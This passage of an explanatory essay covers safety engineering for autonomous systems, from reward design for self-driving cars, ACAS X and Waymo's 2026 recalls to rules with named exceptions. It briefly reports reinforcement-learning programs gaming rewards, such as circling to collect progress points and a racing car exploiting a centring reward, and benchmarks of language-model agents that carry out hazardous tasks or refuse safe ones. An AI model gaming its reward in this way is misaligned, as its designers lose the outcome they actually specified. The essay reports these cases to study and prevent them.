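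This work is possible because the safety formula is separate from the costs, so engineers can retune every cost and run the same check again. The formula has one form that is easy to prove and another that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two forms as a test case for proving that a rewritten model keeps the original's guarantees.

A neural network is harder to check than a table. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describes a small network that learned to avoid other aircraft. The method proved the network safe in only 21,400 of the 185,000 regions where its choice was critical, or about 12%. Because the proofs rely on cautious approximations, the remaining regions are not necessarily dangerous.

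### Rewards for learning to drive

That network was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the expected total. A penalty is a negative reward. Unlike ACAS X, the program doesn't need a model of the probabilities, but it has to have collisions, usually in a simulator, to learn to avoid them.

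The simplest safety reward is a fixed penalty for any collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this penalizes a scrape in a car park as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed. If v is in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 15 m/s is about 50 times the penalty at 2 m/s. Neither version distinguishes a near miss from careful driving, so Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a penalty whenever the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls too low.

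*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that a reward should measure outcomes, such as collisions and arrivals. It cautions against reward shaping, in which designers also reward what they think is good technique. Of the 19 papers it reviewed, 13 used reward shaping, for example by penalising lane changes. That penalty discourages a car from changing lanes even when a pedestrian ahead is behaving erratically. Penalising a short time to collision is less likely to discourage a safe manoeuvre, because it measures danger more directly, but it is still a proxy.

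Even a measure of outcomes can be a poor one. If a car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues prefer the second service.

### The indifference test

To see how much danger published rewards would allow, Knox and colleagues collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 of the 19 papers to study closely. Only one described its learning problem in full, so they wrote to the papers' authors. They had enough detail to do a calculation for nine of the 10.

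The first check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher, although anyone planning a trip would choose to stay parked over crashing.

*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the same flaw. Its reward is 1.5 points per unit of distance, 10 for arriving and −5 for a collision, plus a small bonus for speed. If the unit is a metre, a car that crashes after 10 metres scores at least 10, and a parked car scores 0. A planner with explicit constraints on obstacles chooses the final path, so the car does not rely on the reward alone.

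A reward function can rank the crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. The second check therefore looks for the crash rate at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If p is the chance of a successful trip, this happens when

score for staying parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash.

Suppose a 5 km trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 40 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked unless at least one trip in five ends in a crash. That threshold is one crash per 25 km, or per 22.5 km if the crashed trip counts as half a trip, as Knox and colleagues count it. Other crash penalties give the following results.

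| Score for a crash | Successful trips per crash at indifference | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 4 | About 25 km |
| −1,000 | 100 | About 500 km |
| −1,000,000 | 100,000 | About 500,000 km |

A designer who wants no more than one crash per 500,000 km has to set the penalty for a crash at about 100,000 times the reward for a trip. Few people would guess such a large ratio, and a penalty of −40 against a reward of +10 looks fairly strict until somebody does the calculation.

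Even the most risk-averse of the nine reward functions would allow a driver to crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds in the United States. They reached this rough estimate by multiplying the age group's crash rate by 37, the increase in risk that another study found for drunk drivers. If the estimate were ten times too low, the allowed crash rate would still be about 200 times that of the drunk teenagers. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, to which road safety standards don't apply. The others were research projects, so the result shows what researchers asked their programs to do, but not how safely any commercial car drives.

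A car that passes the test might still take a riskier route to save time, because the test compares driving only with staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money to make such trade-offs visible. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody would add $11.60 to a trip's cost. This sets the weights, but as with any weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the added danger.

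### The case for mild penalties

Researchers have a practical reason to keep penalties small. A program that has just begun to learn may crash on one trip in ten. With a penalty of 40, its average score is still +5, so it keeps driving and improves. With a penalty of a million, the average is about −100,000, and the program may learn never to move.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that the reward should define good driving, regardless of how well the program currently drives. They suggest starting from a program that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They are right about what the final reward should be, but it is less certain that their remedies work, because they did not test them and list the question as future work. Yang and colleagues did start from a model trained on human driving,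 but they kept the small penalty.

The penalties may also be low because of how researchers choose them. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that a reward tuned this way may suit only one learning method and one set of test roads.

ACAS X's engineers also tuned by trial and error, but they could diagnose faults more easily. Their optimisation finds the best table for the given costs and model, so bad behaviour suggests a problem with the costs or the model rather than incomplete learning. They also judged each version by separate measures, such as the risk of a near collision, on encounters recorded from real traffic. Without a separate measure, developers can't tell whether a car crashes because it has learned badly or because its reward favours crashing.

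### Avoiding the penalty without avoiding the danger

A system that minimises a cost avoids whatever carries that cost, which may not be the danger itself. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example from their simplified version of ACAS X. Its model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. An alert in the last five seconds before a collision could not prevent it but would still add a cost, so the optimal choice was not to alert. Real pilots sometimes react faster, and once the model allowed for that, the system continued alerting closer to the point of collision. The early tuning rounds had a similar result, when adding a cost for each alert produced fewer but more disruptive alerts.

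Penalties for delay can make crashing score better than waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that meets a stationary obstacle and loses points for every moment it fails to make progress. If it loses 0.1 points a second for delay and 40 points for a crash, then waiting more than 400 seconds loses more points than driving into the obstacle, provided that the crash ends the trip and the delay penalties. A learning program that expects a longer wait could therefore crash right away. A larger crash penalty only lengthens the wait needed for crashing to score better. A better remedy is to stop penalizing delay when the road is blocked, but then the car needs a reliable way to tell when it is.

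Reinforcement learning has produced many failures of the opposite kind, in which a program repeatedly collects a reward without achieving its purpose. Some programs moved in circles to earn points for progress and never reached the goal. Knox and colleagues found no such blatant failures in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had removed them. They identified only one learned loophole, a milder case in which a simulated racing car missed the fastest line through the bends because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

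### Limiting expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the sum. The designers define a cost separately from the reward and ask the program to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is the most harm they will accept. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a d of 0.00001 allows one crash per 100,000 trips. Designers and regulators can discuss a crash rate more easily than a penalty of a million points.

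A common way to solve the problem is to put the penalty back into the calculation. The program maximises reward − λ × cost, and training raises λ while crashes exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. The penalty's weight therefore adjusts to how the system drives, much as Knox and colleagues' gradually rising penalty would.

Suppose a car has two styles of driving.

| Style | Reward per trip | Crashes |
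|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | One per 50,000 trips |
| Slow | 9 | One per 200,000 trips |

With a limit d of one crash per 100,000 trips, the best solution is to drive fast on a third of the trips and slowly on the rest, which makes the crash rate exactly d. The limit still implies a penalty for each crash, because the two driving styles balance when λ is about 67,000 points per crash. It does not reward the car for being any safer than d requires, so the designers have to choose d expecting the car to crash at that rate.

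The limit also applies to an average, which can hide who bears the risk and how bad the worst case is. A car could meet the limit even if it drove perfectly on motorways but badly near schools. If the cost counts injured people, a system that injures one person every 100,000 trips has the same average as one that injures 50 people at once every 5 million trips. Designers can set separate limits for different roads, or limit the average harm in the worst 1% of trips, but each option adds a number that somebody has to justify.

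Rare harm is also hard to measure. During training, the program may have so few crashes that its estimate of the cost is mostly guesswork, and a limit on an inaccurate estimate does not reliably prevent harm.

A stricter kind of constraint applies to every decision instead of the average. Yang and colleagues' planner applies one, as do the safety filters that keep a vehicle inside its safe set. Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways of adding their proven formulas to ACAS X. The optimisation could put a prohibitive cost on any advisory that the formulas do not show to be safe, the system could apply such a cost in flight, or a separate check could replace an unsafe advisory just before the pilot hears it. They note that the first two leave open how large the cost should be. The separate check doesn't need such a cost when a safe advisory exists, but at more than 10 billion of the table's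 grid points none does. There the system still needs costs to choose the least bad of several advisories that might all fail.

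## Threats the designers did not list

A penalty, a limit or an escape manoeuvre protects a system only against dangers that its designers thought to include. Spacecraft provide good evidence of what designers leave out, because engineers investigate each unexpected event and record what they changed.

Robyn Lutz, a software engineering researcher at JPL and Iowa State University, studied the errors that testers found when they assembled the software of the Voyager and Galileo probes and tested it as a whole. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) counted 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In most of them, the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or the programmers had misunderstood how the software would work with the rest of the equipment.

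The testers caught those errors before the software went into use, but other problems appeared in flight. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 reports of critical anomalies on seven spacecraft, including Galileo, Cassini and Mars Polar Lander. In 44 cases engineers decided that the flight software had to change, and in 11 of those they added a new requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, and four made up for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits. Escaping debris interfered with one spacecraft's ability to work out its position. On another, both units in a redundant pair failed, which overflowed a message queue and restarted the computer.

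None of the 11 changes corrected a requirement that had been wrong. Lutz and Mikulski take this as a sign that testing is good at removing mistaken requirements, while missing ones go unnoticed until something happens in flight. The sample is small, and it probably leaves out the worst surprises, because a lost spacecraft never receives new software. Lutz and Mikulski recommend more thorough hazard analysis but admit it is hard to see how better work before launch could have prevented these changes. In a later article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, they reject the idea that a good process can find every requirement early in development.

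### Known and unknown dangers

The car industry has one standard for faults and another for omissions. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the harm a car can do while everything in it works as designed, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The standard makes developers consider insufficient specifications as well as insufficient performance, according to *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024). The A320's braking logic at Warsaw is an example of an insufficient specification, and a camera that can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun is an example of insufficient performance.

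ISO 21448 divides driving situations according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers try to enlarge this group | Developers change the design or exclude the situation |
| Unknown | Does no harm, but nobody can rely on it | Developers try to discover these situations |

Analysts can find some of the unknown, unsafe situations on paper through hazard analysis. In one common method, they combine each function, such as braking, with guide words such as "none", "too much" and "too late", then ask what could cause each combination and what would follow. Engineers find other situations when they occur during road testing. Analysis and testing both reduce the number of unknown, unsafe situations, but neither can show that none remain.

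How quickly testing shrinks the group of unlisted dangers depends on whether the risk comes from a few common dangers or many rare ones. If a car meets an unlisted danger once every 10,000 miles, and it is always the same one, testers will almost certainly find it within 100,000 miles. The overall rate would be the same if there were 1,000 different dangers, each turning up once every 10 million miles. The next table shows how testing would then go if developers fixed each danger perfectly the first time they saw it.

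| Miles tested | Dangers not yet seen | Average distance between unseen dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 1 million | 905 | 11,000 miles |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 miles |
| 30 million | 50 | 200,000 miles |

Fixing the dangers found in a million miles of driving barely improves this car. The list of fixed dangers also doesn't show the developers how many remain. They can only estimate the remaining risk from how far the car has driven since it last met a new danger. If it drives N miles without meeting one, they can be 95% confident that new dangers occur fewer than 3/N times per mile, so 3 million such miles support a rate below one per million miles. The result applies only to the roads, weather and software tested, so it is less well supported once developers add a city or change the software.

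Some unknown dangers will therefore remain when the system goes into service. Designers have tried several ways of preparing it to meet them.

### Leaving when conditions change

A driverless car can stop driving, or not start a trip, when conditions fall outside its operational design domain. The domain can specify road types, speeds, weather, times of day and a geographic area. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the domain in which a company's driverless cars carry passengers. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo that includes San Diego and Sacramento.

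A domain lists permitted conditions and excludes everything else, but it describes the world by only a few attributes, so it can still admit threats the designers did not list. A dry city street at noon with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour meets every condition even if a film crew has filled it with artificial smoke. The car will leave only if smoke is one of the attributes and the car can detect it.

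Map boundaries and times of day are easy to check, but water on the road is harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Waymo, describes how its cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane they couldn't cross and slow down without stopping. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. Weather limits are a convenient proxy because bad weather is easier to detect than the depth of water on a road. However, they also keep cars off many passable roads, and they don't keep cars away from a road flooded by a burst water main in good weather.

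### Flagging the unfamiliar

Instead of checking a list of conditions, a system can measure how much its present input differs from the data its developers trained it on. This is called novelty detection. A neural network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z. The developers calculate the average list for the training images, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The novelty of a new image is then

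D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

D measures how far an image is from the training average, in units of the normal spread. The system treats the image as unfamiliar when D exceeds a limit. If the training images showed glossy roads only in rain, a glossy road in sunshine would get a high D, even though gloss and sunshine are each common.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Let r be the share of scenes that contain an unfamiliar danger, s the share of those dangers that the detector flags and f the share of harmless scenes that it also flags. The probability that a flagged scene is dangerous is

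p = sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,500 examines 1,000 scenes a day, and one scene in 100,000 contains an unfamiliar danger. If the detector flags 95% of the dangerous scenes and 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 43 real dangers and 45,000 harmless scenes a day, so the probability p that a flag is real is just under 0.1%. By the earlier threshold formula, a car should ignore such a flag unless a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the cars sent a question to a remote worker for every flag, Waymo's staff would face a daily backlog like the one during the San Francisco blackout. For half of the flags to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless scene in 100,000.

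Novelty scores can also fail altogether. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs. A scene of familiar objects can still be dangerous because of how they are combined. If a lorry is carrying traffic lights down a motorway, a detector that looks at objects one at a time would find nothing unusual, and the car behind might brake as if for a red light.

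### Asking a language or vision model

Training on text and images gives large models some information about why a lorry might be carrying traffic lights. *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models* (Elhafsi et al., 2023) discusses this example. Its method uses a language model to check a description of what the car detects for anything that could mislead the car, so nobody has to list the anomaly beforehand.

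Tests show that an agent can have such knowledge and fail to act on it. *SafeAgentBench* (2025) gave agents built on language models 750 household tasks in a simulator, many of them hazardous. When the instructions spelled out a hazardous task in detail, the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the time. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. A designer also needs to know how often an agent refuses safe tasks, since an agent that refused everything would score 100% on the hazardous ones. The benchmark MSSBench (2025) measures both by pairing the same request with a safe picture and a dangerous one. For example, advice on how to practise running is harmless beside a picture of a park but not beside one of a cliff edge.

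A large model may be too slow or expensive to run on every scene, but it can check the scenes that a simpler detector has flagged. Suppose a vision model in the fleet above recognises 90% of the real dangers among the flagged scenes and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones as dangerous.

| | Real dangers flagged per day | Harmless scenes flagged per day | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
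| Novelty detector alone | 43 | 45,000 | 0.1% |
| Novelty detector, then vision model | 38 | 2,250 | 1.7% |

The vision model removes 95% of the false alarms but adds about four misses a day. Responding is now worthwhile if a miss is at least about 60 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 1,000 times. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the vision model does as well on the scenes the novelty detector passes to it as on any others. It may do worse, because the scenes that the detector misclassifies could be the hardest ones. The vision model also can't catch dangers that the novelty detector misses.

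### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Detecting that something is unfamiliar isn't enough to determine how bad it is. A reward function usually gives zero to anything its designers forgot, so a program that follows the function literally treats those things as acceptable. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should instead treat the reward function it was given as evidence about the one its designers intended.

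In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to keep to dirt paths rather than grass. The designer tests the reward on maps that contain only those kinds of ground. The robot then has to work on a map with lava, which the reward doesn't mention. A robot that maximises the stated reward will cross the lava if that is the shortest way.

Let w̃ be the stated reward, w* the intended one and M the maps the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

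P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*).

The last term is the robot's prior belief about what designers want. The term before it is the probability that a designer who wanted w* would have written w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the maps they know, so

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × the value, judged by w*, of what a robot following w̃ does on M),

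where a larger β means a more careful designer.

Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that crossing lava does 10 units of harm and a 90% belief that it does none. The designer could set the penalty for crossing lava at 0 or 10, and chose 0. If the designer's maps had no lava, both penalties would have produced the same behaviour, so the choice is no evidence about lava and the belief stays at 10%. Now suppose the maps did have lava, and the robot would lose 2 units of reward by going round it. With β at 1, a designer who thought lava harmless would choose the zero penalty 88% of the time, and one who thought it harmful would do so only 0.03% of the time. The robot's belief that lava is harmful would fall to about 0.004%. A zero in the reward is therefore evidence that something is harmless only if the designer had a reason to think about it.

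The robot still has to choose a route. If it averages over its beliefs, it crosses, because crossing has an expected penalty of 1 unit (10% of 10) and the detour has a penalty of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst reward that remained plausible. Crossing then has a penalty of 10, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way mostly avoided the lava, including in a harder version where they received only raw measurements of the ground.

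Planning for the worst makes the robot avoid harmless new things as firmly as it avoids lava. It would go around a patch of new asphalt, and if new asphalt surrounded the target, it might not go at all. The method also needs a description of the world in which lava looks different from dirt. If the robot's sensors register both as "flat, brown ground", the robot won't be uncertain about lava and so won't avoid it. The designers must also specify accurately which maps they had in mind, which is difficult when hundreds of people have spent years testing a car's reward.

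### Explaining a surprise

When a spacecraft meets something its software can't handle, people on Earth usually work out a new plan. In November 1999, Deep Space 1's star tracker, which measured the direction the spacecraft was facing, failed before a planned encounter with a comet. Engineers sent the spacecraft new software that made its camera do the star tracker's job. Goal-driven autonomy aims to have the system do part of this reasoning itself. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha describe it as a cycle of four steps in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010).

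1. The system compares what it observes with what its plan predicted.
2. If they differ, it looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a new goal that fits the explanation.
4. It decides whether to pursue the new goal, the old one or both.

Suppose a submersible is surveying the seabed 10.8 km from its pick-up point, with enough battery for two and a half hours. It expects to move at 1.5 metres per second but is making only 1 metre per second. If it is heading into a current of 0.5 metres per second, it will travel home at 2 metres per second, which takes an hour and a half, and it can keep working for almost another hour. If weed has fouled its propeller, the journey home will take three hours, which is longer than the battery will last, so it should surface at once and call a ship. The observation is the same in both cases, and a fixed rule about speed would give the wrong response in one of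 them. A system that can come up with both explanations can test them by turning round for a minute to see whether it speeds up.

Molineaux and colleagues tested their program, ARTUE, on naval scenarios that included unexpected events. It performed well, and removing any main component made it perform worse. But people had written both the world model it used to explain events and the principles it used to form new goals. A submersible whose model contains currents and weed but not fishing nets will explain a net as a current or weed. The method can handle unlisted combinations of listed causes, which include some of the rare events in Lutz and Mikulski's study, but not a cause that is missing from the model.

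A language model could suggest causes that nobody wrote down, but some would be wrong. Letting a system choose new goals also makes its behaviour harder to predict, which is why NASA's drone researchers preferred a table of responses written in advance. One compromise is to let the system choose any goal while a run-time assurance monitor keeps it inside its safe set, although the monitor protects only against the dangers used to define that set.

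### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows how a danger can persist after developers have listed it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and amended in July, documents the first part of the history.

1. On 11 and 19 April, in six separate events, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation kept track of closures.
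2. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
3. On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall the software of 3,871 cars. New software began to reach them on 16 June, and freeway trips resumed on 25 June.
4. Between 1 October and 6 November, cars entered closed lanes eight more times, followed by another three on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes these figures from Waymo's next filing.

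In one of the early November incidents, on the 5th, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. It moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

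On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the passenger permit and the driverless testing permit. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market, although the order applied only in California. It kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel.

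In its June filing, Waymo attributed the spring incidents to two faults. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and at other times it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car that gives too little weight to a row of cones may enter the closed lane to avoid a hazard ahead. Better cone detection would not correct that, so the June software changed the priorities as well. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

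Novelty detection would probably have helped little, because cones, signs and slow police cars are all common on American roads. The car on Interstate 280 had to recognize that the drivers of several slow vehicles were acting together to keep anyone from passing. Software that assesses each vehicle separately would treat the same scene as slow traffic with a free shoulder beside it.

Under ISO 21448, freeway closures had been a known danger since April at the latest. But "closed lane" covers many situations, including planned works, moving roadblocks, missing cones and ramps closed by a single sign. The developers knew of some of these, and they learned of each new one only when a car drove into it.

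### Police hand signals

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed lanes and one over how they handle junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

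A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing bus assumes that the last instruction still holds. Designers have to program software to do the same, and specify when the instruction ends. The car seems to have discarded a signal that it should have kept, whereas Mars Polar Lander probably kept a leg sensor's contact reading too long. Designers can't prevent both mistakes with one general rule about old information, because an officer's instruction normally lasts until the officer changes it, and a contact reading may be out of date within milliseconds.

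Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or were stopping, and then drove on before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm. The filing also mentions features designed to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles. A rule against blocking a bus could well conflict with a rule to stay stopped near one.

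### How a recall revises the specification

In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a dealer, who replaces a part. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so its recalls consist of new software and a public record of why the old software was inadequate. The manufacturer has to describe the defect, the risk, the events that revealed the defect, and the remedy. If it doesn't have a remedy yet, it must file an amended report when it does.

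In requirements engineering terms, the requirement usually stays the same. Waymo wanted its cars to keep out of closed lanes both before and after April. The incidents showed that a domain assumption was false, and the company responded by changing the specification, the domain or both.

| Recall | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software |
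| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes | Weather limits and maps, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software and operating procedures |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips, as an interim measure |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software |

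A company can file a recall after it has installed the fix. Waymo finished installing the hand-signal update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The oldest recall in the table, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 driving systems whose software predated a November 2024 release, which came out six months before the filing. The two November recalls appear to cover the entire driverless fleet, which Rivers, citing the filings, puts at 4,488 cars.

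New software corrects the situations that engineers have understood. Narrowing the domain also protects against situations nobody has described, because a car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane of any kind. That is a good reason to narrow the domain first, as Waymo did in April, May and November. But a robotaxi that avoids freeways is slower and less useful, so there is constant pressure to widen the domain again on the basis of a software fix tested mainly against the incidents that led to it.

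The remedies have an uneven record. The closed-lane incidents resumed a little over three months after the June software reached the whole fleet. Without figures for freeway mileage, it is impossible to tell from the counts whether the remedy failed or only reduced the rate. NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

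Waymo calls the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", says that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or injury, and cites a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. If that figure is right, the reduction matters more to the average road user than a few dozen cases of driving in closed lanes. But it is an average over everyone, and the people these incidents put at risk were mostly road workers in places where they had been promised there would be no traffic. Menon and Alexander's objection to adding up risks applies to such averages too.

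Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway hazards". Waymo can gather evidence on the hazards the DMV names. For example, if its cars pass 30,000 varied closures without entering one, with a specialist ready to take the wheel, Waymo can be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than one in 10,000 closures like those. No similar test exists for "other roadway hazards" because nobody has listed them, so they cannot be sampled.

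## Safety rules written in ordinary language

The California DMV's conditions for Waymo include the phrase "other roadway hazards", which covers fallen trees, sinkholes and dangers that nobody has thought of. No list of thresholds covers so much in so few words. But a car can't compare its sensor readings with a phrase, so a person or a program has to decide whether something ahead is a hazard, and two careful readers may disagree.

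Rules for human drivers and pilots have always depended on this kind of judgement. Sogokon and colleagues note that drivers must take "reasonable care", and that in a driving test the examiner interprets the phrase and watches for breaches. Britain's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words. Researchers who wanted to prove that an unpiloted aircraft would obey them translated only three short passages into logic, because translating the whole document was impractical. One passage requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is "danger of collision", which somebody must also define for a program. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes the general point that behaviour that is obviously reasonable to people is very hard to write down as requirements.

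Designers who want to keep safety rules in words can restrict the language enough that a computer can treat it as logic, or they can give ordinary sentences to a language model and rely on the model to interpret them.

### Rules that name their exceptions

SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are the best-developed example of the restricted approach. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users write them together in the form "when X then Y, unless Z". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules specify how a system responds to particular conditions, while other parts of the design set its overall goals.

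De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, use a firefighting drone as their example. One of its rules amounts to this:

- When the remote operator starts the camera, sound the alarm,
- unless a person is nearby, in which case fly home,
- unless the temperature is above 35°C.

The first exception keeps the drone from sounding a loudspeaker at someone who is probably a firefighter. If there seems to be a fire nearby, the second exception cancels the first without replacing it, so the drone continues its task.

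The word "unless" needs care. People tend to hear "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" as a promise that an undressed user's curtains will stay shut. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence doesn't mean this, because a speaker could add without contradiction that the robot opens them anyway if the user is highly distressed. They therefore translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. The phrase "in which case" fills the gap. With c for the camera command, p for a person nearby and t for a temperature above 35°C, their method turns the drone's rule into

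(c ∧ ¬p → sound the alarm) ∧ (c ∧ p ∧ ¬t → fly home),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "then the drone must". Once the camera command arrives, there are four cases.

| Person nearby | Above 35°C | What the drone must do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Fly home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| No | Yes | Sound the alarm |

The last row depends on a choice that the English sentence does not show. In the formula, the temperature matters only if somebody is nearby. But *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) defines the notation so that any true exception overrides the basic rule. Under that definition, a drone that reaches a fire and detects nobody has no duty to sound the alarm, although an alarm might warn people the drone has failed to detect. Both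 definitions are precise, and a lawyer who approved the English sentence might not know which one the engineers had used.

The rule also relies on a temperature threshold. On a hot summer afternoon the air can exceed 35°C without any fire, and the drone would then have no instruction to keep away from the person beside it. Structured language makes the exceptions easy to read, but every condition still needs a sensor and a limit, which can produce false alarms and misses. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "highly distressed" can be partly true. This avoids a sharp limit on distress, but designers still have to specify how partly true conditions affect what the robot does.

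### How a checker finds conflicts

The main gain from restricting the language is that software can search the rules for contradictions before anyone builds the robot. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this on a home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps a user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
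- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each is sensible alone. The second uses assent as a proxy for respecting the user's autonomy. A program that compares rules in pairs, exploring the sequences of events they allow, finds a sequence like this one:

| Minute | Event | Smoke rule | Fall rule |
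|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User falls and refuses help | Does not apply | No call before minute 4 |
| 1 | Smoke alarm sounds | Call by minute 3 | No call before minute 4 |
| 3 | Deadline for the fire call | Broken if the robot stays silent | Broken if the robot calls |

The robot must make the fire call within two minutes of the alarm, but a refusal bans that call for four minutes. The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the refusal. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by cutting the ban to one minute, so that it always expires before the deadline for the fire call.

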